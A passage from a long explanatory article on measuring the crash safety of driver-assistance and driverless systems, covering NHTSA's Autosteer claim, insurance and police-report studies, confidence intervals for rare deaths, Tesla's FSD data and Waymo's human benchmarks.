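The dilution formula gives a reason to doubt that Autosteer caused such a large drop. Even if Autosteer prevented every crash while in use, total crashes could fall by almost 40% only if the miles driven with it had carried at least that share of the baseline risk. In Tesla's figures for 2025, only about a fifth of major collisions during manual driving happened on highways. Some owners also used Autosteer on other roads, but to explain the drop, they would have had to use it there a great deal and almost never crash.

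R.A. Whitfield, director of Quality Control Systems, a small research firm in Maryland, was also suspicious. "That was an eye-popper," he told the Los Angeles Times (*An agency hid Tesla crash data for nearly two years*, 2019). NHTSA had published neither the number of crashes nor the miles, so nobody could check the result. The firm asked for the data in February 2017 and sued in June. NHTSA refused in July, saying that releasing the data would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". After the court issued an opinion against NHTSA's position, the government handed over the spreadsheet in November 2018, 641 days after the request.

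### The missing miles

The spreadsheet had 86 crashes with airbag deployments in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer was installed and 192 in 235.9 million miles after. The rate fell 39%, from 1.33 to 0.81 crashes per million miles. But Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) found that many of the miles driven before installation were missing.

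NHTSA had asked Tesla for each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed. Tesla instead supplied the last odometer reading before installation and the first one after it. If those readings were 4,000 and 9,000 miles, for example, nobody could tell how many of the 5,000 miles in between were driven before Autosteer was installed. NHTSA left such miles out. If a car had no reading before installation, NHTSA counted zero miles for the period before Autosteer but still counted any crash in that period that deployed an airbag.

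| Mileage record | Cars | Crashes before | Miles before | Crashes after | Miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| Gap between the two readings | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| Only a reading after installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |

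(Another 135 cars had other gaps in their records and hardly affect the totals.)

NHTSA assumed that the cars with neither reading had Autosteer from the day of sale, which may be true of most of them. The cars with only a later reading are a bigger problem. They had 15 airbag crashes before Autosteer, so they must have been driven some distance without it, but NHTSA counted none of that distance. Including the crashes without the miles raises the "before" rate.

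Removing the two groups with no miles before Autosteer leaves 68 crashes in 64.7 million miles before installation and 109 in 116.1 million after. The crash rate then falls from 1.05 to 0.94 per million miles, a drop of 11% instead of 39%. The 11% figure is also unreliable, because the mileage gaps in the second row total about 59 million miles, 2.6 times the miles NHTSA counted before installation for the same cars. If more than about 70% of the missing miles came before Autosteer, the crash rate for that group rose. Quality Control Systems found that the gaps were mostly in cars with few counted miles before installation, so omitting those miles inflated the "before" rate more than the "after" rate.

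Only the 5,714 cars in the first row, 13% of the total, had complete records. Their airbag crash rate rose 59%, from 0.76 per million miles before Autosteer to 1.21 after. In a regression that took mileage into account, the odds of an airbag crash were 2.4 times as high after Autosteer (95% interval 1.57 to 3.8).

The regression does not show that Autosteer made Teslas more dangerous. It also implied that cars driven farther were less likely to crash, which makes little sense unless the data are faulty or crashed cars spent a long time in repair. Quality Control Systems Corp. raised both possibilities and said it could not judge whether Tesla's data were trustworthy. The dataset also leaves out cars that were scrapped before they could receive Autosteer. This lowers the crash rate before installation, because crashes that destroyed a car were counted only if they happened afterward. The firm's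 main conclusion was only that the 40% drop was an artefact of how NHTSA treated missing mileage.

NHTSA did not defend the finding in detail. By May 2018, before it released the data, it was calling its assessment "cursory". When the re-analysis came out, the agency said it was reviewing the report "with interest" and would comment "as appropriate", according to Autocar Pro's *Tesla safety rating labelled 'implausible' in new report*. The two NHTSA officials behind the original analysis had not responded to the firm's invitations to discuss it.

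Complete mileage data would not have shown whether Autosteer reduced crashes, because Tesla had been adding other features too. Some of the miles before Autosteer were driven before the cars had automatic emergency braking, which could account for part of any real drop in crash rates. Quality Control Systems pointed to a better comparison, with Teslas of the same models and years that never received Autopilot. If crash rates fell equally in both groups, Autosteer would not be the reason.

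MITRE (2025), a nonprofit research organisation, found that estimates of crash rates stay reliable even with gaps of several months between mileage readings. It also validated a method called quasi-induced exposure, which can replace mileage with a count of crashes that the system should not affect. Suppose two groups of cars are each hit from behind 100 times, which suggests that they drive about the same amount in similar traffic. If the cars with emergency braking hit the car ahead 50 times and the others 100 times, the rate ratio is 0.5. The method is riskier for partial automation, because a system that brakes for no reason could cause its own car to be hit from behind.

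### What insurers' data show

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) has compared cars with and without a system for many years. HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025) describes its current method. The carmaker supplies the identification numbers of cars with each feature, and the remaining cars of the same models serve as controls. HLDI uses Poisson regression to compare claims per insured vehicle year. The regression adjusts for model, model year, calendar year, state, the density of registered vehicles in the area, and the age, sex and marital status of the driver on the policy.

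To separate the effects of emergency braking and lane centring, an analyst needs cars that have one without the other. Nissan, for example, sold some Rogue SUVs with emergency braking alone, others that also had adaptive cruise control, and others with ProPILOT Assist, which adds lane centring. Comparing each group with the one before it shows the effect of each added feature. When a carmaker sells features only as a package, HLDI can often estimate only their combined effect.

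HLDI studied the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot. It compared 2014 to 2016 Model S cars that had the full set of driver assistance features, including emergency braking, with 2012 to 2014 cars without them. Claims for damage to other people's property were 11% lower for the cars with the features, and claims for injuries to others were 21% lower (Electrek, 2018). Enabling Autopilot was associated with a further 13% drop in collision claims, which cover damage to the insured car, but with no statistically significant change in any other type of claim, according to Quality Control Systems Corp. IIHS also described the benefit of adding Autopilot as limited to collision claims.

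Fewer crashes in which a car runs off the road could produce that pattern, since they often damage only the insured car. But a 13% reduction is large for a system meant for highways. Many collision claims come from car parks and city streets, where few people would have used Autopilot. By the dilution formula, even if Autopilot prevented every claim from the miles it was used on, those miles would otherwise have had to produce at least 13% of all claims. Owners who paid for Autopilot may have been less likely to crash anyway.

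In December 2019, HLDI reported early evidence that Nissan's ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes. In a 2021 update with more data, HLDI found that emergency braking with forward collision warning cut property damage claims by a statistically significant 8%, but that neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT Assist reduced them further.

HLDI also studied BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017. According to a summary by IIHS (2024), property damage claims were 13% lower for cars with emergency braking and 25% lower for those that also had adaptive cruise control. Driving Assistant Plus, BMW's partial automation, brought no further significant reduction. Even the apparent benefit of adaptive cruise control is doubtful, because Cicchino later found that BMW gave cars with this feature better emergency braking, which used a camera as well as radar and worked over a wider range of speeds.

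A useful benefit on highways could disappear in insurance totals. The claims do not show what kind of road a crash happened on, and many come from low-speed bumps that no highway driver-assistance system could prevent.

### Looking only at the crashes that matter

Cicchino tried to reduce the dilution by studying the same Nissan and BMW models in police reports from 17 states for 2013 to 2022. The study counted only crashes that partial automation might prevent, those in which the car rear-ended another vehicle or left its lane unintentionally. It also looked separately at crashes on limited-access highways. Mileage came from odometer readings, and the regression adjusted for state, model, model year, and the driver's age and sex.

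On highways, Rogues with emergency braking had about half the rear-end crash rate of Rogues without it (rate ratio 0.51, 95% interval 0.36 to 0.71). The table shows what partial automation added by comparing cars that have it with cars that have only emergency braking (for rear-end crashes) or only lane departure prevention (for lane departures). Lane departure prevention steers the car back when it drifts.

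| Car and type of crash | Where | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end | Highways | 0.74 | 0.55–1.00 |
| Nissan, rear-end | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less | 0.57 | 0.41–0.80 |
| Nissan, lane departure | Highways | 0.75 | 0.56–1.00 |
| Nissan, lane departure | Highways in low light or darkness | 0.57 | 0.35–0.94 |
| Nissan, lane departure | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less | 0.69 | 0.51–0.93 |
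| BMW, lane departure | Highways | 0.89 | 0.68–1.17 |

On highways, cars with ProPILOT Assist seem to have about a quarter fewer crashes of each kind than similar cars without it. Other differences between the cars or their owners probably explain much of this gap, because it is at least as large on slow roads, where drivers rarely use the system and its lane centring works only behind another car.

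Better headlights are one possible explanation for the difference. IIHS rated the basic headlights on these Rogues as poor, and cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better ones, which fits the larger difference in the dark. But according to IIHS, better headlights of this kind cut night-time single-vehicle crashes by only about 15%, so they cannot explain a 43% difference on their own, let alone fewer rear-end crashes.

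The slow-road results can also serve as a rough correction to the highway ratio. If 0.57 reflects only differences between cars and owners, the corrected ratio is 0.74 ÷ 0.57, or 1.3, with an interval from roughly 0.8 to 2.0. A ratio of 1.3 would mean that ProPILOT Assist increased rear-end crashes on highways, but the data are too sparse to conclude that. Only 73 of the highway rear-end crashes and 54 of those on slow roads involved cars with ProPILOT Assist.

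Another weakness of the correction, which Cicchino acknowledges, is that odometer readings don't show how many miles were driven on each type of road. People who commute on highways have more reason to pay for lane centring. If the owners of these Rogues drove 10% more of their miles on highways than other Rogue owners did, the true highway ratio for rear-end crashes would be 0.67 instead of 0.74. They would also have driven less on slow roads, which would make the system look better there than it is. Different driving patterns could therefore be part of why ProPILOT Assist looks ineffective.

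For BMW, the interval includes a one-third reduction in lane departures and a 17% increase. The study found no clear benefit, but it could easily have missed one, because many drivers seldom use partial automation even on highways. In one study that Cicchino cites, drivers with two versions of a Volvo system used it on 8% to 20% of their highway miles. In another, drivers who used Super Cruise had it on for 40% of the highway miles where it was available, but it was never turned on in 28% of the cars that had it. If the BMW drivers were like those with Super Cruise, s would be about 0.29 for highway crashes. A system that halved the risk would then give a total ratio of 0.86, close to the 0.89 that Cicchino found.

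### Why IIHS calls it a convenience feature

IIHS president David Harkey told Reuters in March 2024 that cars with partial automation had no fewer insurance claims than cars without it, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024). He later described partial automation as "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

The label rests partly on the contrast with emergency braking, which cuts rear-end crashes by about half in several studies. Drivers mostly leave emergency braking on, and it can act on any trip. Partial automation helps only when the driver turns it on, which most do only occasionally. It also uses sensors similar to those of the car's emergency features, so it may fail in the same situations.

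Partial automation on highways could prevent only a small share of all crashes. In 2021, 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States were rear-end crashes or unintentional lane departures on interstates. If drivers used partial automation for half of all interstate miles, it could prevent at most about 3% of all crashes, and emergency braking already prevents some of the same ones.

IIHS is also worried about drivers' attention. In several studies, drivers looked away from the road more often, and for longer, when partial automation was on. Calling partial automation a safety feature might encourage people to trust it more than they should. "Convenience feature" is a sensible default for regulators and buyers, but the crash studies can rule out little, and the systems may still prevent some crashes.

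A study of General Motors cars is consistent with the BMW results. According to Cicchino, it found no meaningful difference in rear-end or lane departure crashes on limited-access highways between cars with and without Super Cruise. Another study found less hard braking with Super Cruise on than in manual driving under similar conditions, though this is weaker evidence than a count of crashes.

### Newer systems

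Most of this evidence comes from old systems, which is the best objection to the IIHS position. The BMWs date from 2013 to 2017, the Nissans from 2017 to 2019, and the Teslas from the first generation of Autopilot. Cicchino calls the BMW and Nissan systems early designs that don't represent what the companies sell now, and IIHS accepts that newer systems may be more effective.

HLDI's recent work on Mazdas supports this objection indirectly, because crash avoidance features have improved. Emergency braking alone was associated with a 13% drop in property damage claims, and the largest and newest package with a 39% drop, according to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026). Injury claims against Mazda drivers fell by 9% with emergency braking alone and by 21% with the largest package, although the 21% drop was not statistically significant. The study covered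 11.3 million insured vehicle years and model years up to 2023. None of the packages included lane centring, so the results do not show whether partial automation has improved too.

Much of the improvement came from emergency braking that detects pedestrians and from automatic braking in reverse, which prevents bumps in car parks. A fatigue alert added no benefit beyond these, possibly because it works only above 41 mph and after about 20 minutes of driving. Better emergency features also leave fewer crashes for partial automation to prevent.

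The objection is stronger for FSD (Supervised) than for newer highway systems. Because FSD also works on city streets, where most crashes happen, its owners can use it for a much larger share of their risk. Suppose that share is 40% for regular users, and that FSD really has the rate ratio of 0.51 implied by Tesla's North American figures. Their total rate of major collisions would be

1 − 0.4 × (1 − 0.51) = 0.80

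A 20% drop would be large enough to find in insurance data, if claims fell as much as major collisions. But the comparison would have to use regular FSD users. FSD accounted for only 7% of the miles in Tesla's main comparison, so the drop across all Teslas would be 3% or 4%.

HLDI would need Tesla to say which cars had FSD and when, because owners can now subscribe by the month and a car's identification number does not change when they do. It could then compare subscribers with non-subscribers in the same state who own the same model, year and hardware, and check whether the subscribers already had fewer claims before they signed up. It would also need each car's monthly mileage. Someone who subscribes only for a summer road trip will drive much more that month, mostly on highways, and could have more claims than usual even if FSD makes each mile safer.

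## How many miles a comparison of deaths needs

Deaths are much rarer than the airbag crashes in Tesla's collision figures. At the 2024 rate, Americans drive 84 million miles for each road death, so a fleet of cars no safer than average could easily cover tens of millions of miles without a death. To interpret such a record, an analyst needs to know how much a count of rare events varies by chance.

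### The rule of three

The usual tool is the Poisson model, which assumes that events happen independently of each other and at a constant average rate. If r is the rate per mile and n is the number of miles, the expected number of events is r × n, and the chance of seeing exactly k of them is

P(k) = e^(−rn) × (rn)^k ÷ k!

For zero events, this formula reduces to e^(−rn). At the 2024 US rate, the expected number of deaths over 84 million miles is 1, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−1), or 37%.

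The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate after a record with no events. The limit is the rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, a proofreader who finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen pages can be 95% confident that the book has at most one error per 100 pages.

Tesla's European dashboard lists no major collisions for cars using FSD in 3.4 million miles on North American arterials in the first quarter of 2024. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.88 collisions per million miles. Tesla gives 1.08 because it uses a two-sided interval, which replaces the 3 with 3.7. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 0.59 per million miles on the same class of road, so FSD could have had a higher underlying collision rate than manual driving and still had no collisions in those miles.

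Deaths fit the Poisson model less well than fatal crashes do, because one crash can kill several people. The four fatal crashes that Tesla reported for July 2026 killed seven people. A death rate is therefore somewhat more uncertain than the formula implies.

### RAND's 275 million miles

The best-known use of this calculation is *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation. They asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the US average. They used the 2013 average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

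3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million ≈ 275 million miles

A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The calculation assumes that the software stays the same throughout, that the cars drive a representative mix of roads, and that there are no deaths. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

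*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) cites an earlier estimate by Bryant Walker Smith. He calculated that an automated vehicle would have to drive 300 million miles on representative roads, without human help or a fatal crash, to show with 99% confidence that it has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. For crashes of any severity, the distance was 725,000 miles. That is about 400 times shorter because crashes are much more common than deaths, which is why researchers so often study crashes instead.

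Tesla's customers were driving 29 million miles a day with FSD by April 2026, so they cover RAND's 275 million miles in about ten days. But that distance is enough only to compare a record of no deaths with the national average. The next table shows the distances for harder tests and for a fairer baseline. The fairer baseline is the rough rate of 23 driver deaths per million vehicle years for three 2020 Tesla models, converted to miles by assuming 12,000 miles a year. The last two rows give the distance needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if the baseline is known exactly.

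| Aim | US average, 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles | Tesla drivers, about 0.19 deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher, with no deaths | 250 million miles | 1.6 billion miles |
| Detect a rate half as high | 2.2 billion miles | 14 billion miles |
| Detect a rate 20% lower | 15 billion miles | 96 billion miles |

A fairer baseline raises the distance needed about sixfold, because new, heavy cars have so few driver deaths. FSD's total reached about 12 billion miles in July 2026. At the Tesla drivers' rate, about 23 drivers would have died in that distance. If Tesla published a complete count of deaths with FSD on, researchers could just about tell whether FSD halves that rate, but they couldn't distinguish a 20% reduction from chance.

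### One death in 130 million miles

In 2016, Tesla had one death to compare with the national average. To find the range of rates consistent with a single death, an analyst calculates how low or high the expected number of deaths would have to be to make that result unlikely. If 0.025 deaths were expected, the chance of one or more would be only 2.5%. If 5.57 were expected, the chance of one or none would be 2.5%. Dividing both numbers by 130 million miles gives a 95% interval from 0.02 to 4.3 deaths per 100 million miles.

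Tesla's figure for the US average, one death every 94 million miles, or 1.06 per 100 million, is well inside that range. Autopilot could have been anywhere from four times as deadly as the average to more than 50 times safer. If it had been exactly as deadly as the average, the expected number of deaths would have been 130 ÷ 94, or 1.4, with a 60% chance of one death or none. Tesla's claim of "a statistically significant improvement in safety" was therefore wrong even if its choice of baseline was fair.

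The record would have been inconclusive even without the crash in Florida. If nobody had died in those 130 million miles, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the national rate. The second death and the updated total of 222 million miles narrowed the range only to between 0.1 and 3.3 deaths per 100 million miles.

If Autopilot's true death rate was 28% below the average, as Tesla's two figures implied, Tesla would have needed about 8.6 billion miles of Autopilot driving for an 80% chance of showing the difference, and it had only 1.5% of that.

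### When chance stops being the problem

With more than about 20 events, the approximation used earlier for the IIHS intervals works well. The random error is 1.96 divided by the square root of the count, so halving the error takes four times as many events.

In February 2026, Tesla reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles with FSD, which gives a random error of about 7% (1.96 ÷ √830). Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had more than 16,000 major collisions in about 35 billion miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada, which gives an error of about 1.5%. The manual collision rate was therefore about 2.4 times the FSD rate, with a range of only about 2.3 to 2.6 after allowing for random error.

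Bias, rather than chance, is the main source of uncertainty in Tesla's 2026 figures. Adjusting for the mix of roads alone lowers the factor to about 1.9, well outside that interval, and adjusting for selective use could lower it further.

### How matching uses up the data

Matching reduces bias, but it also divides the crashes into smaller groups. Tesla's 2025 study recorded 382 major collisions with FSD, which gives a random error of 10%. Sorting them into four classes of road leaves only 29 on arterials. If Tesla also sorted them by day or night, wet or dry road, and five driver age groups, the resulting 80 groups would average fewer than five collisions each, and the random error in a typical group would be about 90%.

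Tesla's figures for local access roads show what happens when an analyst splits a small count further, in this case by quarter.

| Local access roads, 2025 | FSD, major collisions | FSD, per million miles | 95% interval | Manual, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 4 | 0.24 | 0.06–0.61 | 1.08 |
| April to June | 14 | 0.64 | 0.35–1.07 | 0.97 |
| July to September | 16 | 0.53 | 0.30–0.86 | 0.95 |
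| October | 15 | 1.16 | 0.65–1.91 | 1.03 |
| All ten months | 49 | 0.60 | 0.44–0.79 | 1.00 |

FSD appears to cut major collisions by 78% in the first quarter's data alone, but to raise them by 12% in October's. Chance would produce swings this large only about one time in 75, so something else may have changed too. But this road class has the most uneven results of the four, and choosing it after seeing them makes the pattern less surprising.

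An analyst who matches on many variables doesn't have to judge each group separately. They can compare just the total number of collisions with the total expected at manual rates. This keeps the overall error near 10% as long as every group has plenty of comparable manual driving. But if people almost never drove a certain road by hand in certain conditions, there would be no reliable manual rate to apply to the FSD miles there.

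Deaths are much rarer than collisions, so a comparison of deaths would run short of data much sooner. The site Tesla Death counted six FSD deaths by October 2026. Even if that count were complete, the expected number could be anywhere from 2 to 13, and sorting the deaths by road or weather would leave fewer in each group. IIHS's figures for single models have wide intervals because they too are based on few deaths.

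### Tesla's European customers

FSD reached European customers in April 2026, so its record there is still short. In July, Tesla reported no major collisions in 41.9 million kilometres on highways and six collisions in 23.8 million kilometres on other roads, according to IT之家. Tesla claimed that FSD was 8.5 times safer than manual driving on highways.

A factor of 8.5 cannot be calculated from zero collisions, because that would require dividing by zero. Tesla must have replaced the zero with something else, perhaps one collision. By the rule of three, the upper limit on FSD's rate is 3 ÷ 41.9, or 0.072 collisions per million kilometres. The rate for manually driven Teslas in the same countries was 0.237, according to the counts Tesla published in September. FSD's rate was therefore at most 30% of the manual rate, so the data support a factor of at least 3.3 before any allowance for bias.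 That is a strong result for a record with no events, because at the manual rate there would have been about ten collisions, and the chance of seeing none would have been about one in 20,000.

By late August, the FSD Supervised record covered 102 million kilometres and 12 collisions. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*, gives the counts behind Tesla's claim of 4.1 times fewer crashes and writes that Reuters verified them. But Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote* attributes the counts to Tesla. The table compares FSD's collisions with the number expected at the manual rate. The intervals ignore the smaller uncertainty in the manual rate.

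| Roads in five EU countries | FSD distance, km | FSD collisions | Expected at the manual rate | FSD's advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 65.5 million | 3 | 15.5 | 5.2 | 1.8–25 |
| Other roads | 36.6 million | 9 | 25.0 | 2.8 | 1.5–6.1 |
| Both, matched by road type | 102.1 million | 12 | 40.5 | 3.4 | 1.9–6.5 |

Tesla's factor of 4.1 does not account for the mix of roads. Highways made up 64% of the distance driven with FSD but 45% of the distance driven manually. Comparing the two on the same mix of roads lowers the factor to 3.4, and allowing for chance, the true value could be anywhere from about 2 to 6.5. Chance could also easily explain the drop from 5.2 in July to 4.1 in September, so the drop is not evidence that FSD got worse.

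It is unclear how severe these collisions were, and the European counts may include some minor ones. The collision rate for manual driving on European highways works out at 0.38 per million miles, almost twice the rate of major collisions on North American highways, yet Tesla says both major and minor collisions are less frequent in Europe. The comparison also has the weaknesses of Tesla's North American study, since about 70,000 owners chose to use FSD and chose when to switch it on.

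None of this is much evidence about deaths. Tesla's European figures do not include a death count. Even if nobody died in those 102 million kilometres (63 million miles), the upper limit on the death rate would be 4.7 per 100 million miles, four times the US average.

### Substitutes for crashes

When Tesla first applied for approval in Europe, it had no customers there to study. Its engineering drivers had covered 793,000 miles with FSD, too few to compare crash rates. So it used surrogate measures, which are events that are more common than crashes and are supposed to rise and fall with them. Tesla chose automatic emergency braking, hard braking, rapid acceleration, hard cornering, horn use and indicator use.

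Tesla gives a reason for each. Emergency braking acts only when a collision is imminent, so fewer activations should mean fewer near misses. For hard cornering, Tesla cites a study that found more crashes on curves where more drivers exceeded a sideways acceleration of about 3 metres per second squared. Indicators help other people predict what a car will do. These arguments are plausible, but the evidence is often indirect. The curve study, for instance, compares places, so it does not show that software that corners gently crashes less than a person.

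In October 2026, Claims Journal published a Reuters investigation, *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech*, for which seven traffic-safety researchers examined Tesla's method. They said that honking and indicator use are poor signs of crash danger, and that hard braking can be a better one, although its relation to crash rates is not well established. They also objected to comparing Tesla's trained drivers with ordinary owners. All seven said the study gave no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

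Tesla argues that measurements from its engineering drivers reflect the software because these drivers intervene as little as possible. That is a fair point about acceleration and cornering, but it does not solve the problem of small samples. On European local access roads, emergency braking activated 37 times in 54,000 miles with FSD. That rate was 4% above the rate for manual driving, with an interval from about 26% below to 44% above.

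North American data offer a direct test of the surrogates, because Tesla has both surrogate events and collisions there. Off the highway, drivers used the indicators almost exactly as often with FSD as without it (a ratio of 0.994), yet major collisions were about half as common. Indicator use therefore missed a large difference in crashes. Emergency braking did change, but by too much. A crash rate can be split into two parts:

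crashes per mile = surrogate events per mile × crashes per surrogate event

A surrogate gives the right rate ratio only if the last part is the same for both groups, and the table shows that it differed.

| Road class, North America, 2025 | Rate ratio, emergency braking | Rate ratio, major collisions | Braking events per major collision, FSD | Braking events per major collision, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
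| Highways | 0.27 | 0.55 | 263 | 557 |
| Arterials | 0.20 | 0.31 | 239 | 383 |
| Urban collectors | 0.19 | 0.50 | 115 | 304 |
| Local access roads | 0.16 | 0.60 | 94 | 344 |

On local access roads, there was one major collision for every 94 emergency-braking events with FSD, compared with one for every 344 in manual driving. FSD may prevent many of the harmless activations, such as when a driver brakes late behind a slowing car, without preventing as many of the dangerous ones. Counting emergency-braking events overstated FSD's benefit on every class of road. The European customer data show the same pattern, with 13.8 times fewer emergency-braking events but only 4.1 times fewer collisions.

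A car can also score well on a surrogate measure without being safer. If the software fails to detect a pedestrian, the car does not brake for that person and so records no hard braking. A carmaker can program a car to signal at every turn without making it any better at avoiding collisions.

Minor collisions are a much better substitute, because their rate ratios in the North American study were fairly close to those for major collisions. They also cause harm, so reducing them is worthwhile even if the reduction doesn't predict anything about severe crashes.

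A substitute measure of safety is acceptable when earlier data show that it predicts the difference in crashes between the same kinds of groups, here software with a supervising driver and a person driving without the software. Emergency braking does not yet meet that standard, but it can still serve as a warning. If activations doubled after a software update, on the same roads and with the same drivers, Tesla would have good reason to withdraw the update without waiting for enough crashes to prove that it had made driving less safe.

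Tesla uses major collisions as a substitute for deaths when it claims that FSD saves lives. If FSD mostly prevented slow collisions in towns, it could halve the number of airbag crashes but prevent far fewer than half of the deaths.

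## How driverless-car benchmarks are matched, and what carries over

Waymo, part of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles this way in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes its miles and crashes for each place, along with a benchmark for human drivers there. This method is a good example of what can replace a national average, though Waymo's crash record doesn't show how safe Tesla's software is.

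### Building the benchmark

Companies that run driverless cars have had to report even slight contacts to NHTSA, while police records leave out most scrapes. Waymo therefore compares only outcomes it can identify in both sets of records, such as crashes that injured someone or deployed an airbag.

It also measures both sides in crashed vehicles per mile. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. If a company's cars crashed at the average rate, comparing its crashed vehicles per million miles with the 1.9 figure would make them look almost 1.8 times as dangerous as they are. Tesla avoids this mistake because its national figure counts crashed vehicles.

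The crash and mileage data for human drivers come from state records for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, so the results apply to surface streets.

Even within a county, dense areas have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. Waymo divides the map into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the share of its own miles there. This is standardisation again, with places instead of road types. Here is an invented example. A city centre has 6 injury crashes per million miles and the suburbs have 2. People drive a quarter of their miles in the centre, so the county average is 3. If taxis drive three quarters of their miles there, the right benchmark is

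(0.75 × 6) + (0.25 × 2) = 5

Driverless taxis with 4 injury crashes per million miles would look a third worse than the county average, even though they crash 20% less often than people driving in the same places.

Next, Waymo corrects the human injury rate for unreported crashes by dividing it by 0.68, NHTSA's estimate of the share of injury crashes that drivers report. Without this correction, Waymo's latest advantage in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the human rates for airbag crashes or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

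Waymo calculates a 95% interval for each outcome. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from its own fleet, which is much smaller than the human fleet it is compared with. Waymo calculates that adding more human miles barely narrows the interval once the benchmark covers more than 100 million. A carmaker therefore gains almost no precision by using the whole country as its baseline instead of a few large cities.

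### Waymo's results

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles and sorts the crashes into eleven types. According to Jang's summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Injury crashes involving a single vehicle also fell significantly.

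The newest update has almost five times as many miles.

| Outcome, through June 2026 | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo (or the benchmark car) | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

The first row compares about three Waymo crashes with the 58 expected at the human rate. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

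The last two rows show how much the definition of an airbag crash can affect the result, even when both sides of the comparison use the same definition. Waymo's headline figure is the less favorable one, which includes crashes where only the other vehicle's airbags deployed. Tesla doesn't count those crashes as major collisions.

The reduction also varies by type of crash. The next table shows injury crashes.

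| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of the injury crashes that remain. A driverless car can do less to prevent these, because it cannot stop another driver from running into it.

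### An independent check

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas, again without freeways. To adjust for under-reporting of human crashes, they read the companies' crash narratives and kept only those crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police, rather than raising the human count. They kept 22% of the 736 crashes across all companies.

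Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. Some of the smaller groups have too few crashes to interpret. For instance, Waymo's rate in Austin was 3% above the human rate, based on only two crashes.

The two sets of rates agree overall but differ greatly in San Francisco. The table compares Waymo's benchmark with the human injury-crash rates from the IIHS study, adjusted with Waymo's correction for unreported crashes.

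| City | IIHS, injury crashes per million miles | With Waymo's correction | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The IIHS and Waymo benchmarks agree almost exactly in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's is 3.6 times as high in San Francisco. The most likely reason is that IIHS used the whole urbanised area, while Waymo gives more weight to the places where its taxis drive most. With the lower benchmark, Waymo's advantage in San Francisco would be 64% instead of 90%. The higher benchmark is probably fairer for taxis that work in the dense parts of the city, but the result depends heavily on this weighting. Waymo publishes its miles for each map cell, so other researchers can check it.

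### Recent cars as the baseline

Waymo's main benchmark includes old cars, so it shares one weakness of the national average. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, addressed this by using a stricter benchmark of newer human-driven cars. This is the closest driverless-car research has come to a comparison with peer vehicles.

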